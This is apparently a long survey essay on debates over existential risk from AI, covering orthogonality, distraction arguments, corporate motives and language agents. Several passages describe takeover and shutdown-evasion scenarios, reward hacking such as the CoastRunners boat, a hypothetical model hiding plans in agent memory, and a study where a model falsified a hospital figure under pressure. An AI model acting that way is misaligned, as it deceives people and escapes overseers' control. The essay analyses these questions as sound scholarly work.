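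This criticism is partly right. Goal misgeneralisation could produce a system that passes every test and then does something its developers never intended. Chalmers's definition covers dispositions as well as behaviour, so it includes what a system would do in situations it has never met, which its past record may not reveal. Anyone who wants to predict a powerful AI therefore has good reason to care about its internal workings. They most need to know what the system aims at and how it chooses its actions. Also knowing whether it was conscious may not improve the prediction.

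### Predictions that machines would never match people

Turing's 1950 paper lists things that people said a machine would never do, including learning from experience, using words properly and enjoying strawberries and cream. Judged by their behaviour, machines now do the first two.

Later sceptics have usually offered more general reasons. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi wrote that a Turing machine, the mathematical model of what a computer can do, lacks "the intelligence even of a mouse". In *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2017), he accepted that human-level AI was logically possible but called it "utterly implausible", because nobody knew how to begin building it and people understand so little about their own brains. His earlier *Singularitarians, atheists, and why the problem with artificial intelligence is H.A.L* (2015) criticised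 people on both sides, including those who believe that there are things computers cannot do.

Developers have built AI without a theory of the brain. As the political scientist Yascha Mounk remarks in his conversation with Wright, if AI had depended on understanding how brains work, nobody could yet have built even the early version of ChatGPT. In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, Floridi also describes AI as "successful agency without intelligence", and offers this as a reason not to expect the scenarios of science fiction. But a machine that acts successfully without what Floridi would call intelligence could be exactly the kind that the behavioural version of the takeover argument is about.

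Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, go further and say that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, a complex dynamic system that no one can model mathematically in a way that would let it run on a computer. Saba (2022), reviewing the book, called it perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), they add that engineers cannot build a machine to rival even a crow. Smith allows that machine learning can beat people in confined settings with fixed rules, but denies that this would enable it to discover the rules of an arbitrary activity in the open world.

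The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) that they have shown only that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, and have not ruled out other kinds of theory. He adds that a perfect model of the brain may be unnecessary, or even unhelpful. Their argument also works only if copying the brain is the only way to get human-level intelligence, and developers did not make language models by copying a brain. Even a sound proof that AGI is impossible might not refute Carlsmith. His argument requires systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as breaking into computers, and a machine could do that while being worse than a crow at finding food.

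Later events count against the book's more specific claims. According to Simon (2023), it argues that machines will not master human language. ChatGPT came out about three months after the university announced the first edition. By 2026 AI could do much more than converse, and the account of Christiano's lectures treats mathematics as already automated. Gowers recounts that Jacob Tsimerman announced he was leaving mathematical research immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, partly because he saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed. Landgrebe and Smith kept their core argument in the second edition (2025). They could reply that a machine that writes fluently still hasn't mastered a language, because it understands nothing. That is Searle's point about the Chinese room, and, as in 2014, it does not show that such a machine would be safe.

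Dennett also dismissed the idea of takeover, although his intentional stance is useful to people who fear it. In *The Singularity* (Dennett 2015), he said the idea had the earmarks of an urban legend. He thought people habitually credit machines with far more understanding than they have, and he feared this would lead people to give machines authority they did not deserve. For example, a doctor who overrules a diagnostic program that is more reliable than any doctor risks a malpractice suit, so each decision to rely on the program makes sense. Meanwhile, people's own skills deteriorate. Kulveit and colleagues later described a similar process, but they expect people to hand over control because the machines are good at the work. Dennett worried that the machines would be clueless, and he thought warnings about superintelligence distracted people from this more pressing danger.

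## The view that talk of extinction is misdirected

One of the most common objections in the press to warnings about superintelligence is Dennett's complaint that they draw attention away from more urgent dangers. People who make this objection can accept that machines could become very capable. They think talking about extinction helps AI companies and makes it easier to neglect people AI is already harming. Other critics add that humans would have many chances to stop a dangerous machine.

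### Gebru, Mitchell and other critics

Gebru became known for studying harms that AI was already causing. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial facial recognition programs made many more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with other people. She left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute.

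She Writes AI's *Warnings Ignored* quotes Gebru's objection that, by treating AI as a powerful agent in its own right, "we are asking the machine to be ethical". If a hiring program turns down good applicants because of their race, a court could hold responsible either the company that built the program or the one that chose to use it. Gebru thinks that describing AI as an independent being lets such companies escape blame.

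She also worries about who makes decisions. According to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she told CNN that hypothetical scenarios about autonomous machines draw attention away from discrimination, opaque decisions and the power of a few companies. If governments treat AI purely as a security matter, they may settle questions about it without public debate. In MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, she accuses OpenAI of using difficult mathematical results to persuade the public that superintelligence has arrived. She says that this attracts investors and that politicians write hasty laws based on press releases.

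Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts the danger itself. In a 2024 interview with El País, she called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and said that a superintelligence would probably care about human values. She thinks the focus on extinction distracts from what matters now. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that she also blames the field's vocabulary, because words such as "thinking" and "understanding" make computer processing sound more human than it is. If Mitchell is wrong about superintelligence, much of her case fails, but Gebru's point about responsibility still holds.

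Other critics ask why people trust the industry to describe the danger. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objects to how news coverage decides who counts as an expert. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) recommends assigning a low probability to near-term catastrophe because, in 60 years, nobody had observed AI improving itself recursively or pursuing misaligned goals strategically, while job losses and concentrated power were already real. But most of those 60 years are weak evidence, since no machine of the 1980s was capable of such strategy. The paper also predates the Hugging Face incident.

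### The distraction argument, premise by premise

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Torben Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three popular criticisms. (One of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.) They do not attribute every premise to a particular critic. Their version of the Distraction Argument has two premises.

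1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects: it increases hype and investment; technology executives dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation; AI companies frame public discussion around future risks; and political leaders focus their legislation on possible future AI.
2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the real harms that AI causes today.

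The conclusion is that discussing extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find this largely unsupported. Funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Executives in other industries have long dominated policy debates, usually by playing down dangers, as tobacco companies did. Legislators also addressed present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

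They also reject the second premise, because attention to one risk can increase attention to others. They concede there may be some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for example, might help people now but do little to prevent a takeover.

Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, before extinction became a major topic in American politics. Present harms still had powerful advocates in April 2026, when Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* described people worried about catastrophe as a very junior partner in the coalition against AI. Environmental and labour groups had larger lobbies. But Swoboda and colleagues' examples can't rule out that politicians who act on both kinds of risk would have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

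### Testing whether extinction stories distract readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about existential risks from AI. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

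Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines affected these ratings. A dagger marks effects that remained statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28† (1–5 scale) | – | +0.25† (1–5); +0.31 (1–10) |
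| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18† (1–5) | – | +0.12 (1–5); +0.14 (1–10) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 (1–10) | +0.07 (1–10) |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 (1–10) | +0.11 (1–10) |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but did not reliably make them less concerned about immediate harms. The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 fits the distraction argument best, but its corrected P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants in the third study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

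This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make readers forget about bias or job losses. But participants can rate two dangers highly without giving anything up, whereas editors have limited space and foundations have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes herself told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

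Experts' worries are also spread across many risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts chose the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5 and disinformation with 22.1. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises more when people hear about threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

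### How likely a danger must be to deserve attention

A serious enough danger could justify warnings of extinction even if they take some attention away from present harms. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) makes this case in *Big bang, low bar*, against a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

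Price gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers warned that cold weather could make the shuttle's rubber seals fail, but managers overruled them and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a crude upper limit on the risk to the whole species that we should accept from AI. By that standard, people who want to dismiss the danger have to be extremely confident that they are right, and he doubts that Nature's editors had grounds for such confidence.

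Price sees no need to choose between caring about present and future risks. His principle is a strong reply to anyone who would ignore extinction altogether, but governments cannot use it to decide how to divide their money. It might also let anyone demand attention by describing a big enough disaster. Price relies on experts to identify the credible warnings, and adds that the probabilities people give for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. That will not satisfy Bender, who disputes who counts as an expert.

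### Who profits from the warnings

AI companies could benefit from frightening people. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, observes that a technology able to wipe out civilisation should also be able to handle a customer's emails, though he allows that the risk may be real and the warnings sincere. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes the same point about investors, who might put enormous sums into a technology that powerful. Companies might also want strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked in June for mandatory safety testing, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would make this accusation.

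Anthropic's plan to go public strengthened such suspicions. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that a leaked prospectus gave 80 of its 261 pages to risks and fewer than 50 to business figures. The company wanted a valuation of $2 trillion, about twice that of its previous funding round. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) notes that the public filing in October kept the warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In the filing, Anthropic also suggested that it was best placed to deal with these risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A cynic will read this as advertising, but companies also list dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves if investors later sue, so the filing is weak evidence for either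 reading.

Some of the companies' conduct is harder to explain as marketing. Amodei called in September for a coordinated slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. OpenAI held back a new model that did badly in safety evaluations, and Altman signalled that it would postpone its own share sale. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that talk of extinction encourages politicians to call for pauses, which could hurt companies that need to grow quickly.

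In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who co-founded the company Adaption, asks why leaders who control the technology do not act on their fears in their daily work. She also objects to a few large companies setting the pace for everyone else. Anthropic still planned to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips. Common Dreams' *'Global Financial Crisis?* recounts that when AI executives met President Trump at the White House, they signed a commitment to police their own models. Executives could be sincere and keep building because they expect a less careful rival to take their place, but that reasoning also suits their business.

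*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) gives the best evidence that company leaders did not invent these fears to sell products. Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Many worried researchers have never worked for a large AI company, whereas Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who says he is not worried, runs one worth $3 billion. Alexander concludes that the marketing theories are clearly false. His evidence shows that the fears are older than the companies, but a sincere belief can still be good for business, and a company can choose when to publicise it.

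### Whether a useful warning is true

A burglar-alarm salesman profits when people fear burglars, but you would need crime figures to know how many burglars there are. His motive matters if his word is the only evidence you have. The same applies to AI company staff who say they fear extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) thinks that Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, can testify to what people at AI companies believe, but that some of his other claims are speculative or outside his expertise. By contrast, readers can check the premises of an argument such as Carlsmith's without trusting anyone's motives.

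A true warning can also do harm. Even if AI could end humanity, a company might use that danger to get rules that keep out its competitors, and officials might use it as an excuse to neglect people whom AI treats unfairly. Gebru's concern about power would then remain even if she were wrong about extinction. Showing that the danger is real, and not a marketing story, does not show that the people warning about it should decide what to do.

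### Fixing human failings instead

Swoboda and colleagues call another popular criticism the Argument from Human Frailty. "Frailty" covers ignorance, carelessness and malice, in organisations as well as individuals. They reconstruct the argument as follows.

1. AI poses an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
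3. Therefore, people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. There are other good reasons to reduce those frailties.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios involving AGI, superintelligence or takeover.

On this view, there is little need to discuss extinction in order to prevent harm from AI. Suppose an engineer connects an untested AI agent to a power grid because a manager wants quick results. Better training and stricter rules might prevent an accident without anyone thinking about superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times commentary takes a similar view of AI systems that break into computers, and blames the people who encouraged the behaviour and then stopped watching.

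Swoboda and colleagues agree that correcting ordinary failings would prevent many serious harms, but they reject the conclusion. Researchers in separate laboratories might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combines their work. Defenders could call the failure to coordinate a frailty, but then every technological accident would involve frailty, and the first premise would not help anyone identify what to fix. People may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. Humanity may also get only one chance with a superintelligence, and some failings may be impossible to correct in time.

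### Chances to intervene

Their remaining reconstruction, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, grants that a superintelligence might be possible and might have goals that conflict with ours.

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include deciding whether to build it, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down.
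3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

It follows that humans can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is simply "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would want to preserve humans while it depended on them for energy and chips. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people would not notice a murderous AI and turn it off. (He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, mainly through misuse.)

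Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would work once a superintelligence exists. It could make money on financial markets, hack into military networks and keep copies of itself in many places, so people might be unable to cut off its resources or shut it down. This reply assumes that superior intelligence would let it succeed at all these things, which sceptics dispute. The decision whether to build such a system looks like a more promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognise the danger beforehand and cooperate to avoid it. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter requested.

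Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that people could prevent a catastrophe, not that they will. OpenAI's decision to hold back a model shows that a company sometimes does exercise restraint, but governments have been less decisive. In The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, accepts that AI needs guardrails but insists that America must not lose its lead over China. Even the journalist Karl Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, says that America's public-interest regulators no longer function. If he is right, people should not count on them to intervene in time.

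## Whether greater intelligence brings better goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that nobody can count on machines becoming kinder as they become more intelligent. If they did, people would have less need of regulators and off switches. Bostrom originally wrote, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, so you can't infer a point's position on one from its position on the other.

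### The defence from Hume

Bostrom draws support from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot make anyone act. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact, including facts about what is good, and still have no desire to do good. *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the thesis, also compares it to Hume's view but points out that Bostrom's claim is narrower, because it concerns only skill at solving problems and not reason in any richer sense. "Efficiency" might be a better word for this skill than "intelligence".

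Some philosophers think Hume was wrong, so Bostrom gives three ways the thesis could be true even if they are right. An AI might have another desire strong enough to override any motivation from its moral beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent but never acquire beliefs that can motivate it. Or its design might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires, yet still pursues a goal.

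Bostrom also borrows an example from Yudkowsky to show how easily people project their own motives onto other minds. Covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist seems to have assumed that any creature would find her attractive, without considering that a giant insect might not. People may be making the same mistake when they assume that every intelligent mind would see a reason to be kind.

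### Possible minds and likely ones

AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) distinguishes two readings of the thesis. On the weak reading, a highly intelligent machine with terrible goals is possible, so developers should work on a system's goals as well as its abilities. On the strong reading, bad goals are likely by default. Its proponents treat an AI's final goal as a random draw from all possible goals, and think few of those goals would leave room for humans.

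The weak reading is enough to answer someone who says that a superintelligence would be too wise to hurt us, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. That requires the strong reading or other evidence about the goals developers will actually produce. The strong reading does not follow from the weak one. A novelist could write any sequence of words, and most sequences are gibberish, but novels generally aren't, because novelists don't choose words at random. Developers don't choose goals at random either, though they may still get them wrong. Carlsmith and others therefore rely on reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation rather than on a count of possible goals.

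Even the weak reading has exceptions. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) points out that some goals might be stable in one environment and not in another. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) gives an example in which a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps a paperclip maximiser and reads its code. If the captive changes its goal to preserving ecosystems, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. There will be more paperclips if the captive changes its goal, so it does. Cases like this show that an intelligent agent can have reason to give up its final goal, but not that the new goal will usually be kinder.

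### Would a superintelligence see what is right?

Many people doubt that a being far wiser than any human could fail to notice that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung sets out the following version of this objection, which he attributes to Häggström.

1. There are moral facts, which hold whatever anybody thinks of them. Philosophers call this moral realism.
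2. It is possible to know these facts, and a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. This is moral internalism.
4. Therefore, a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right.

The objection needs both realism and internalism, because the machine would have nothing to discover if there were no moral facts, and it could discover them and not care if internalism were false. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism, but only 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

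*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt them whether or not its designers want it to, a conclusion that would worry many developers. But a machine that understood morality perfectly and ignored it would presumably not count as a genuine moral agent, and the argument gives no reason to think that developers will build one that does.

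Many internalists also hold a weaker view than step 3. They think moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other desires can outweigh the motivation. You can sincerely judge that you ought to visit a sick aunt and still stay at home. On these views, a superintelligence might have no moral motivation, or too little to stop it from doing what it judges to be wrong.

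Dung argues that the objection fails even if the strongest form of internalism is true. He imagines an amoralist, such as a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives good moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist. They deny only that the professor is making real moral judgements, because those would motivate the professor. They would likewise deny that a machine was making a real moral judgement if it said "killing is wrong" and then turned everyone into paperclips, but Dung points out that this is not comforting. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and it does not limit what engineers can build.

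A machine incapable of real moral judgement could still be better than any human at hacking, strategy and persuasion, which is all that Carlsmith's argument requires. Someone could object that such a machine would be missing some knowledge and so would not be a superintelligence. That might be right as a matter of definition, but the argument doesn't depend on calling the machine a superintelligence.

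A more modest objection is that intelligence makes good goals likely, though not certain. In a summary of his paper, Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great twentieth-century scientists supported Nazi Germany. This is weak evidence about machines, because the scientists had human feelings and upbringings, and we do not know how much their intelligence influenced their politics.

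The philosopher Peter Railton has a better argument. He suggests that learning to respond to what matters morally may be so closely tied to learning to respond to evidence in general that engineers could not easily remove one without damaging the other. As support, he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning does not make anyone want to act on it. That is true, but it may not fully answer Railton, who could say that a system acquires some concern for people as it learns about the world. If so, the strong reading of orthogonality would be in doubt, though the weak one would still hold.

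### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for existential risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce that case to two premises, the orthogonality thesis and what they call the singularity claim, which is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

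General intelligence is the kind humans have, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding means to a given goal. Müller and Cannon compare general intelligence to a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war, and instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out orders.

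1. The two premises support the conclusion only if "intelligence" means the same thing in both.
2. If it means general intelligence, orthogonality is doubtful, because a generally intelligent agent could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do.
3. If it means instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim is doubtful. A chess program is superb at finding means to its goal, but it knows nothing beyond the board and threatens nobody.
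4. No other sense of the word makes both premises true.
5. Therefore, the usual argument is unsound.

Müller and Cannon illustrate step 4 with an imaginary, enormously powerful Go program. People who fear AI expect it to realise that it cannot win if somebody switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but nobody expects it to realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon think it arbitrary to suppose that a machine could reason beyond the game about how to win but not about ethics or what matters.

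Häggström replies that such a machine could think about promises as well as anyone. He distinguishes the ability to consider a claim from the ability to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If the Go program uses "better" to mean "leads to more wins at Go", then "keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal" is also false, and a very intelligent program will reject it. Häggström admits that this depends on what "better" means, and that the question is less settled if moral realism is true.

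His more important reply is that an agent reflecting on its goal would judge any alternative by that same goal. A paperclip maximiser that considers preserving ecosystems instead needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard, it should usually keep its current goal. It could understand its whole situation and abandon any plan while still pursuing the same goal.

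This is the best answer to Müller and Cannon, because it shows how one kind of intelligence could satisfy both premises. An agent needs a broad view of the world to take control of it, and it can use that view to choose means without ever replacing its final goal. Müller and Cannon partly anticipate this when they consider adding the assumption that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation, but they say that this assumption needs its own defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. Häggström and Dung would reply that the assumption is the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what an agent wants and does not limit what it knows.

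Some readers of Müller and Cannon's paper have made two further replies. One is that the first premise is stronger than necessary, since a serious risk requires only that a superintelligence *could* escape human control. The other is that people who reflect on their goals do not all reach the same conclusions. On reflection, one parent might let a child win at chess and another might decide that the child should learn how to lose. Nationalists in two countries could both become much wiser and still favour their own side. Reflection would make a superintelligence safe only if it reliably led to goals that were good for us, and a machine that started with good goals might abandon them through reflection.

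Müller and Cannon could answer that humans sometimes change what they ultimately care about, whatever the theory implies. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning. That seems hasty, since people have starved themselves for a cause. He also suggests that humans and AI systems may just differ in this respect, which is more plausible but depends on how developers build the systems.

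The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its mind in this way would never have been a paperclip maximiser. This reply works because he defines the maximiser as having a fixed final goal, but it leaves open whether real AI systems will have one. If a system has many vague and conflicting aims, reflection might change it a good deal, for better or worse.

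Dung offers some evidence from reinforcement learning that greater skill need not improve a system's goal. Developers can choose almost any score, and a system can become extremely good at maximising it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI system earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to sail in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same targets again and again. Dung allows that this may not hold for systems with much broader abilities, since perhaps only some goals are compatible with learning to do so many things. He also says it is harder to identify the final goal of a system trained in other ways.

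### Values learned from text

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they do most of their early learning from human writing, which is full of human values. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly write something like "wrong". On this view, a model will also never propose human flesh as a raw material when designing a paperclip factory, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

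Heylighen adds that no machine could work the way Bostrom imagines. Even with a small vocabulary, there are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers to a question, and no computer could check which of them best served a single goal. An intelligent system must consider only the few relevant options, and Heylighen thinks it needs a rich set of values to pick them out. But judging what is relevant to a goal does not require moral values. A burglar looking at a house ignores the colour of the curtains and notices the open window. Heylighen's argument counts against an agent that compares every possible plan, but an agent could still be good at finding a few effective plans and not care whom they hurt.

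Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini draw a more careful conclusion in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They use "language agent" to mean a program that stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences and repeatedly queries a language model for its next action.

Researchers put such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One of them, Sam Moore, started the day with the goal of running in a local election, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

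Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents avoid much of the trouble with badly chosen rewards. Researchers tried to teach a robot to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent's user can write "put the red bricks on top of the blue bricks", and the language model distinguishes stacking a brick from flipping it. The user can also add limits such as "do not harm humans", and anyone can read the agent's plans and stop the agent if the plans look dangerous.

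They illustrate how this might affect the risk with the last four premises of Carlsmith's argument, assuming somebody builds AGI. The table shows his probabilities and two ways of reducing them.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Larger reductions | Smaller reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Power-seeking | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| Disempowerment | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
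| Catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four together | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The results are only as reliable as the reductions, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose as illustrations. The two sets of reductions give results that differ by a factor of nearly 40, so the table mainly shows how much the result depends on whether written goals control what an agent does.

One worry is that the underlying model might have goals of its own. If told to organise a Valentine's Day party, it could write what looked like a party plan but served some other purpose. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody tells the model that its answers steer an agent, so it has no reason to mislead anyone. Its weights do not change while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term plot only by writing notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

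This reply is weaker now that companies train models specifically to work as agents, since such a model can identify itself as an agent. AI Frontiers warns that, although imitation gave early language models fairly human aims, reinforcement learning could push newer ones back towards the strange behaviour that the orthogonality thesis led people to expect. A reader of the online version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper questions how well language agents would plan. People plan with everything in their heads, but a language agent has only its written beliefs and desires, and the reader asks how much of a human's real beliefs and desires text can capture.

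### Knowing what is right and doing it

A model can understand the sentence "do not harm humans" perfectly and still harm someone. Its answers to questions about harm show whether it understands the value. To tell whether the value motivates it, we have to see what it does when harming someone would help it finish a task. A language agent is safe only if its actions in that situation match its answers.

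Current models clearly understand a good deal about morality. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people rated a model's moral advice at least as highly as that of professional ethicists. It also cites evidence of "moral hypocrisy", in which a model's judgements about particular cases do not fit the principles it endorses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between knowing what is right and doing it widens sharply when models work as agents, and that some models that do well on tests of moral judgement act destructively under pressure.

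Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, measured this gap in five small models that anyone can download. Each of the 248 scenarios in the main set included some pressure to do wrong. Each model received every scenario twice, in separate conversations. In one it reasoned about what somebody else ought to do, and in the other it took that person's place and had to choose immediately from the same list of options.

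In one scenario, Dana works in the office of a hospital where emergency patients wait 38 minutes on average. The state pays a bonus if the average is below 30, and the bonus funds three jobs, including Dana's. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model from the research institute Ai2, judged that Dana should enter the true figure. When given Dana's role, the model entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

Under pressure, OLMo-3 acted against its own judgement in about one in five of the scenarios that passed a screening. The screening selected scenarios partly by how the model had acted in them, so this is not its general rate of wrongdoing. Without the pressure, the model acted against its judgement in about one in ten of the matching scenarios, a difference only just distinguishable from chance. A finer measure, based on the probability the model gave to each option, showed a small but clearer effect.

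The comparison between models matters more for the orthogonality thesis. Meta and Ai2 each took the same base model, already trained on text, and trained it further in their own way. Under pressure, Meta's version moved away from its own judgement, while Reblitz-Richardson could detect no such effect in Ai2's. Two models can therefore start with the same moral knowledge and differ in how far they act on it. This counts against Heylighen's view that values come with knowledge, at least if he means values that reliably guide action. It also counts against the strong reading of orthogonality, because one of the two training methods produced a model whose actions stayed close to its judgements.

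These were small models choosing from lists in invented situations, so the results do not show how often the most capable systems would do the same. They also do not show that any model had a hidden final goal. OLMo-3 behaved more like a person who gives in to temptation than like a paperclip maximiser. Both OLMo-3 and Meta's model acted more in line with their own judgements when they thought about the stakes first.

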